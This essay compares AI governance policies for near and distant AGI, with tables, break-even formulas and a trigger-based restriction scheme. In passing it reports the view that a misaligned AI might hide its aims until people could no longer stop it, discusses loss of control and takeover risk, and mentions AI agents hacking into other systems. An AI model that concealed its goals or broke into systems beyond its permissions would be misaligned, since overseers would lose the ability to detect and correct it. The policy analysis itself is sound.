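Adoption-first policy, product-safety rules and resilience all make sense even without AGI. The White House put adoption first in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It aimed to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centres and encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though it also told officials to test leading models for national security risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to promote adoption, but they don't think regulation has to hinder it. For example, after American aviation authorities set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

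The European Union's AI Act has product-safety rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies that sell AI for these uses must manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor think such categories can be too broad. An insurer might use AI to decide claims, or only to turn scanned forms into text, which is fairly harmless.

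Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience policies, which help society withstand harm, into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise, and the third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and defences against known risks. They think these three groups would help however AI develops. The fourth group includes open-weight models and several competing regulators, and they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

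Other policies allow for the possibility of AGI. The EU's rules for general-purpose models put duties on a model's developer, whatever customers do with the model. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the EU presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test it for severe dangers and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and measures in Illinois also put duties on developers of the most advanced models. Nonproliferation policies go further by limiting who may build or hold powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models.

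The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under it, the United States and China would agree to slow AI research and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal between the same two countries that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until AI development can proceed safely.

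The tables give rough judgements of how each approach would deal with five kinds of harm, based on what it requires of companies and governments.

**If AGI is far off**

| Approach | Accidents | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption first | Relies on companies and courts | Helps defenders who adopt AI | Relies on companies | Helps if competition lasts | Offers little help |
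| Product-safety rules | Strong in the uses they cover | Weak, as criminals ignore them | Require human oversight | Little effect | Little effect |
| Resilience | Improves reporting and recovery | Strong, as it protects likely targets | Adds several backstops | Spreads access | Funds training and safety nets |
| Duties on developers | Catch some faults early | Add some safeguards | Reveal some incidents | Little effect | Little effect |
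| Nonproliferation | One fault can affect everyone | Delays attackers but weakens defenders | Little benefit | Makes it worse | Little effect |
| Plan A | Some benefit from inspections | Limits attackers at high cost | Little benefit | Gives two governments great power | Delays some of it |

**If AGI is near**

| Approach | Accidents | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power | Job loss |
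|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption first | Multiply as use grows | Attackers move before defenders | No protection | Leading developers can pull far ahead | Offers little help |
| Product-safety rules | Miss systems inside laboratories | Weak, as criminals ignore them | Miss systems inside laboratories | Little effect | Little effect |
| Resilience | Limits the smaller ones | Helps, but may be too slow | Open models may make it worse | Helps unless one developer pulls ahead | Safety nets may be too small |
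| Duties on developers | Give earlier warning | Add safeguards to leading models | Give warning but may not stop work | Make secret projects harder | Little effect |
| Nonproliferation | Leaves fewer projects to watch | Delays access | Leaves fewer projects to watch | Leaves power with very few | Little effect |
| Plan A | Inspectors watch research | Monitors almost all computing power | Pauses until alignment improves | Lets many companies catch up | Pays a citizens' dividend |

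Nonproliferation and Plan A depend most on how close AGI is. Product-safety rules depend on it less, but they cover finished products, and an AGI could do great harm before its developer sold it. Few of the approaches do much for people who lose their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger safety nets and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts, while Plan A would pay everyone an income.

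### If AI turns out to be ordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that restricting who may build powerful models reduces competition. If only a few companies may build them, most products will depend on those companies' models, and a flaw in one model will affect every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restriction would also leave fewer people to look for flaws, since only the licensed companies' own researchers would have the deep access that much safety research needs.

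Restriction can also weaken defenders. If a model refuses to look for flaws in software, neither criminals nor the people who run a power grid's computers can use it to find them. A determined attacker can train another model, but a small utility probably won't. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that a government that relies on keeping AI scarce will neglect its other defences and have little protection if someone steals or leaks a model.

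In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan add that enforcement would become steadily more intrusive. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI, and estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To widen that gap, governments would have to license new models and restrict online access to them. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would do the same for each later technology with dangerous uses, and so gain permanent power over what people may build and publish.

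They don't oppose every restriction. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By these standards, they consider export controls on chips modest. They also think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. A few months can help a good deal, but only if defenders such as the makers of browsers and operating systems spend them fixing flaws. The case against restriction is therefore much stronger when a restriction would create a lasting monopoly than when it would give defenders a short head start.

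### If AGI is close

The case against waiting is that some preparations take years and can't be hurried once the danger is obvious. Kokotajlo makes this case in an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He thinks a misaligned AI might hide its aims until people could no longer stop it, so developers couldn't rely on finding and fixing faults one by one. He expects alignment to take more than a year, and doubts that even ten years would be enough for people working without help from AI.

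The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A, argues that there could be danger even if a company did align the first superintelligences, because a handful of people, or even one person, might control all of them for some months. By then it could be too late to pass a law or negotiate a treaty, because they might be able to ignore both.

Growth in computing power makes waiting riskier. Kokotajlo points out that if countries stopped just short of self-improving AI and started racing again years later, they might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and the race would go even faster. AI computing capacity has recently grown about tenfold every two years, so a government that puts off a decision for two years may face a much faster race.

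Plan A tries to deal with all of this through four principles:

- Buy time by preventing runaway self-improvement, while allowing steady progress.
- Make AI research public, though not customers' conversations with AI.
- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- Keep the deal reversible, by destroying the data centres built under it if it collapses.

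Under the plan, AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two countries then pause. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says the pause can't last forever, because the longer it goes on, the more likely the deal is to break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did, and the easier it becomes to train a dangerous AI on hardware that someone could hide.

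The plan relies on the kind of physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan think AI lacks. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips already in use, most of which are in enormous data centres. This is a good answer to the comparison with uranium for training the largest models, but a weaker one for finished models, because running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it.

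The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That delay seems to depend on slowing progress in algorithms as well as controlling chips. If algorithms kept becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, then in a little over three years the hidden chips could do what the country's whole stock can do today. This doesn't refute the estimate, because today's AI is well short of an intelligence explosion. But the plan also makes research public, so the secret project could copy every improvement.

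Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. Alexander acknowledges that the scenario assumes America makes good decisions, while other countries behave as they would in real life. This is a fair way to describe an ideal, but it is little evidence of how a real government would use so much control over computing.

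### What a needless slowdown would cost

Alexander admits that if AI will bring only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s", he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't really matter. A reader objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that it would matter, because a slowdown would delay those innovations for no reason. The reader is right, but the delay would do less harm if AI's impact is slow. Firms that need decades to use existing models lose less when better ones arrive a few years late.

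Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would transform society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Narayanan, from the opposing camp, also thinks today's models could transform the economy. So lost growth is a fairly weak objection to a temporary slowdown, at least from anyone who holds the normal-technology view. Some losses would still be serious, such as the deaths of patients whom an earlier drug could have saved. But Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger objection, which is that a slowdown would give power to governments and the companies they license.

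### The break-even probability

One way to choose between the two errors is to compare their expected costs. Suppose a needless restriction costs D, a timely one saves R after subtracting its own costs, and p is the probability that the restriction is needed. The restriction pays if pR is greater than (1 − p)D, which means that:

p > D / (D + R)

If R equals D, the restriction is worthwhile when the probability is above 50%. If R is nine times D, the threshold falls to 10%, and if R is 99 times D, it falls to 1%. Someone who believes AGI is unlikely in the next ten years could therefore still support restrictions, if they think being unprepared would do far more harm than being needlessly cautious.

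This is too generous to restriction, because it assumes that a restriction works whenever it is needed. If it works only in a share q of those cases, and costs D when it fails, the threshold becomes:

p > D / (q(D + R))

If R is nine times D, a restriction that works half the time is worth imposing only if the probability of AGI is above 20%. One that works a tenth of the time is never worth imposing, even if AGI is certain. So people who agree about when AGI will come can still disagree completely about nonproliferation if they disagree about whether governments can enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation could make a catastrophe more likely. R would then be negative, and no probability of AGI could justify the restriction.

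Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations altogether. They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating p, and that D and R are just as doubtful, since we can't even be sure whether some policies would help or harm. The answer also depends on people's values. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live as a victim of extinction could make R practically infinite, and the threshold would fall to zero. Any restriction would then be worthwhile however small the risk, a conclusion they regard as absurd.

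Their other objection is that people disagree about how much liberty is worth. They believe a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They saw this concern in the 2024 dispute over California's AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars who thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority.

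Narayanan and Kapoor would replace the calculations with two rules. Governments should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and policies that people with very different values can accept. These rules are sensible and justify much of what resilience requires. They don't settle the policy disputes between the two camps, because leaving AI unrestricted also depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

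Open-weight models show the difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote them for now and improve their readiness to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Anyone who supports the next open release is judging that model unlikely to be catastrophic, even if they never put a number on the probability. The principle about liberty also applies to both sides. People who live near a chemical plant can reasonably object to a danger that its owner considers small, and people can likewise object when a company puts them at risk because it believes it can control its AI.

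### How long rules take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027, and some of them to August 2028. Even the earlier date is six years and eight months after the proposal, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow more than 2,700-fold over that period.

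If a government waits until the end of 2028 for clearer signs of whether AGI is near, and then takes as long as the EU did to bring rules into force, its rules would start in August 2035. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. If strong AGI arrives on any of those dates, the rules would start after it or at best a few months before.

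Regulation need not take as long as it has in the EU. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, but the ones lawmakers later added began to apply in August 2025, well before the high-risk duties. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A narrow law about a few companies can evidently take far less time than a broad one about a whole economy. Slowness also has some advantages. If the EU had finished its law in 2022, it might have fixed categories that made little sense a year later, which is one of the dangers Narayanan and Kapoor see in early regulation.

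A treaty would also need time for engineering and negotiation. Alexander reports that the technology to monitor data centres for Plan A would take one or two years to develop. Waiting is safe only if a clear warning comes early enough to finish these preparations before AGI arrives. This argument doesn't depend on estimates of D or R, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to cost-benefit calculations don't apply to it.

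### From "overhyped" to "super intelligence"

Official opinion can change much faster than the law. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, a White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His reasons, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), were that the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were becoming more specialised. He thought none of this should happen if one company's AI were improving itself and leaving the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

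Sacks's evidence counts against a runaway leader in 2025, but it has much less bearing on when AGI will arrive, because several companies could approach it side by side. The AI Futures Project also doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that Sacks called the race highly dynamic and said the situation could change. But policymakers may remember his conclusion better than this caveat. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* quotes him describing predictions of mass job loss as "as overhyped as AGI itself", and warns that preparing for transformative AI would now seem less urgent.

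Less than fourteen months later, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page document that commits the companies to safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

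The new term doesn't show that the White House now expects AGI. It covers every kind of AI, including the chatbot on a government website, and the order gave officials 60 days to propose a definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding".

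The companies' promises are better evidence of a change than the name. They agreed to monitor the alignment of their models during training as well as after release, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release. These precautions address dangers that arise inside a laboratory, which an adoption-first policy largely leaves to the companies. The government had begun to hedge, but had not given itself the power to stop anything. Congress could easily have spent the same fourteen months on a single bill, and one based on the confidence of August 2025 would have looked outdated before it took effect.

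### Measures that suit both cases

Some policies would be worth having whichever camp is right. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors agree on quite a long list, although they expect very different futures:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
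- The law should better protect whistleblowers, as well as outside researchers who test AI for dangers.
- Governments should hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret progress in AI research.

They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because people learn about its strengths and weaknesses by using it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for more general points of agreement. They argue that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if people keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers keep the world stable enough to make that possible. Few people would disagree, but this gives legislators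 much less practical guidance than the joint statement does.

The break-even formula helps explain why the camps can agree on such measures. Audits and expert staff cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so D is small and so is the threshold. Some preparations for Plan A also cost relatively little. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would later add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A government could develop the hardware without deciding whether to slow AI down, and could then negotiate sooner if it had to.

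But someone has to act on the information. If an auditor concludes that a model is dangerous, the joint statement doesn't specify who must act, or how. Its authors probably wouldn't agree on an answer, because they disagree about whether control without alignment would still work on superhuman AI.

The White House accord has the same weakness. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. This goes some way towards the audits in the joint statement. But Business Standard notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A board that received an alarming report would have to decide for itself whether to delay a profitable product, knowing that competitors might not delay theirs.

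### Deciding in advance

Governments could close part of this gap by agreeing beforehand what they will do if certain evidence appears. A legislature might pass a law now that would limit the largest training runs only if the pace of AI research doubled while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a law more easily than an immediate restriction, because the limits would rest on something that had happened and not only on a forecast. The law would also be one concrete way to stay ready to change course, as they recommend.

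This example shows how much a trigger of this kind could help. Suppose there is a 12% chance that AGI comes within ten years and makes a restriction necessary, and that R is nine times D. Suppose also that the trigger has a 60% chance of going off if that happens and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The table gives the expected loss from each policy, with D set at 1.

| Policy | Loss from needless restriction | Loss from missing restriction | Total |
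|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Restrict now | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Restrict if the trigger goes off | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| The same, but too late half the time | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The trigger cuts the expected loss by more than a third compared with restricting now, and by almost half compared with never restricting. All the figures are illustrative, and Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept them as a basis for policy. But as the last row shows, if the restriction comes too late in half the cases where the trigger works, the trigger does no better than restricting now.

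A trigger can fail in other ways. AI companies hold most of the data on the pace of their research, so a company that wanted to avoid the restriction could measure less or report later. Officials would need legal access to the companies' records to deal with this. Lawmakers could also repeal the law when it was about to become expensive, especially if a rival country had no equivalent, and preventing that would probably take an international agreement. Officials would also need trained inspectors and working equipment on the day the trigger went off, which means paying for them while AGI still looks far away.
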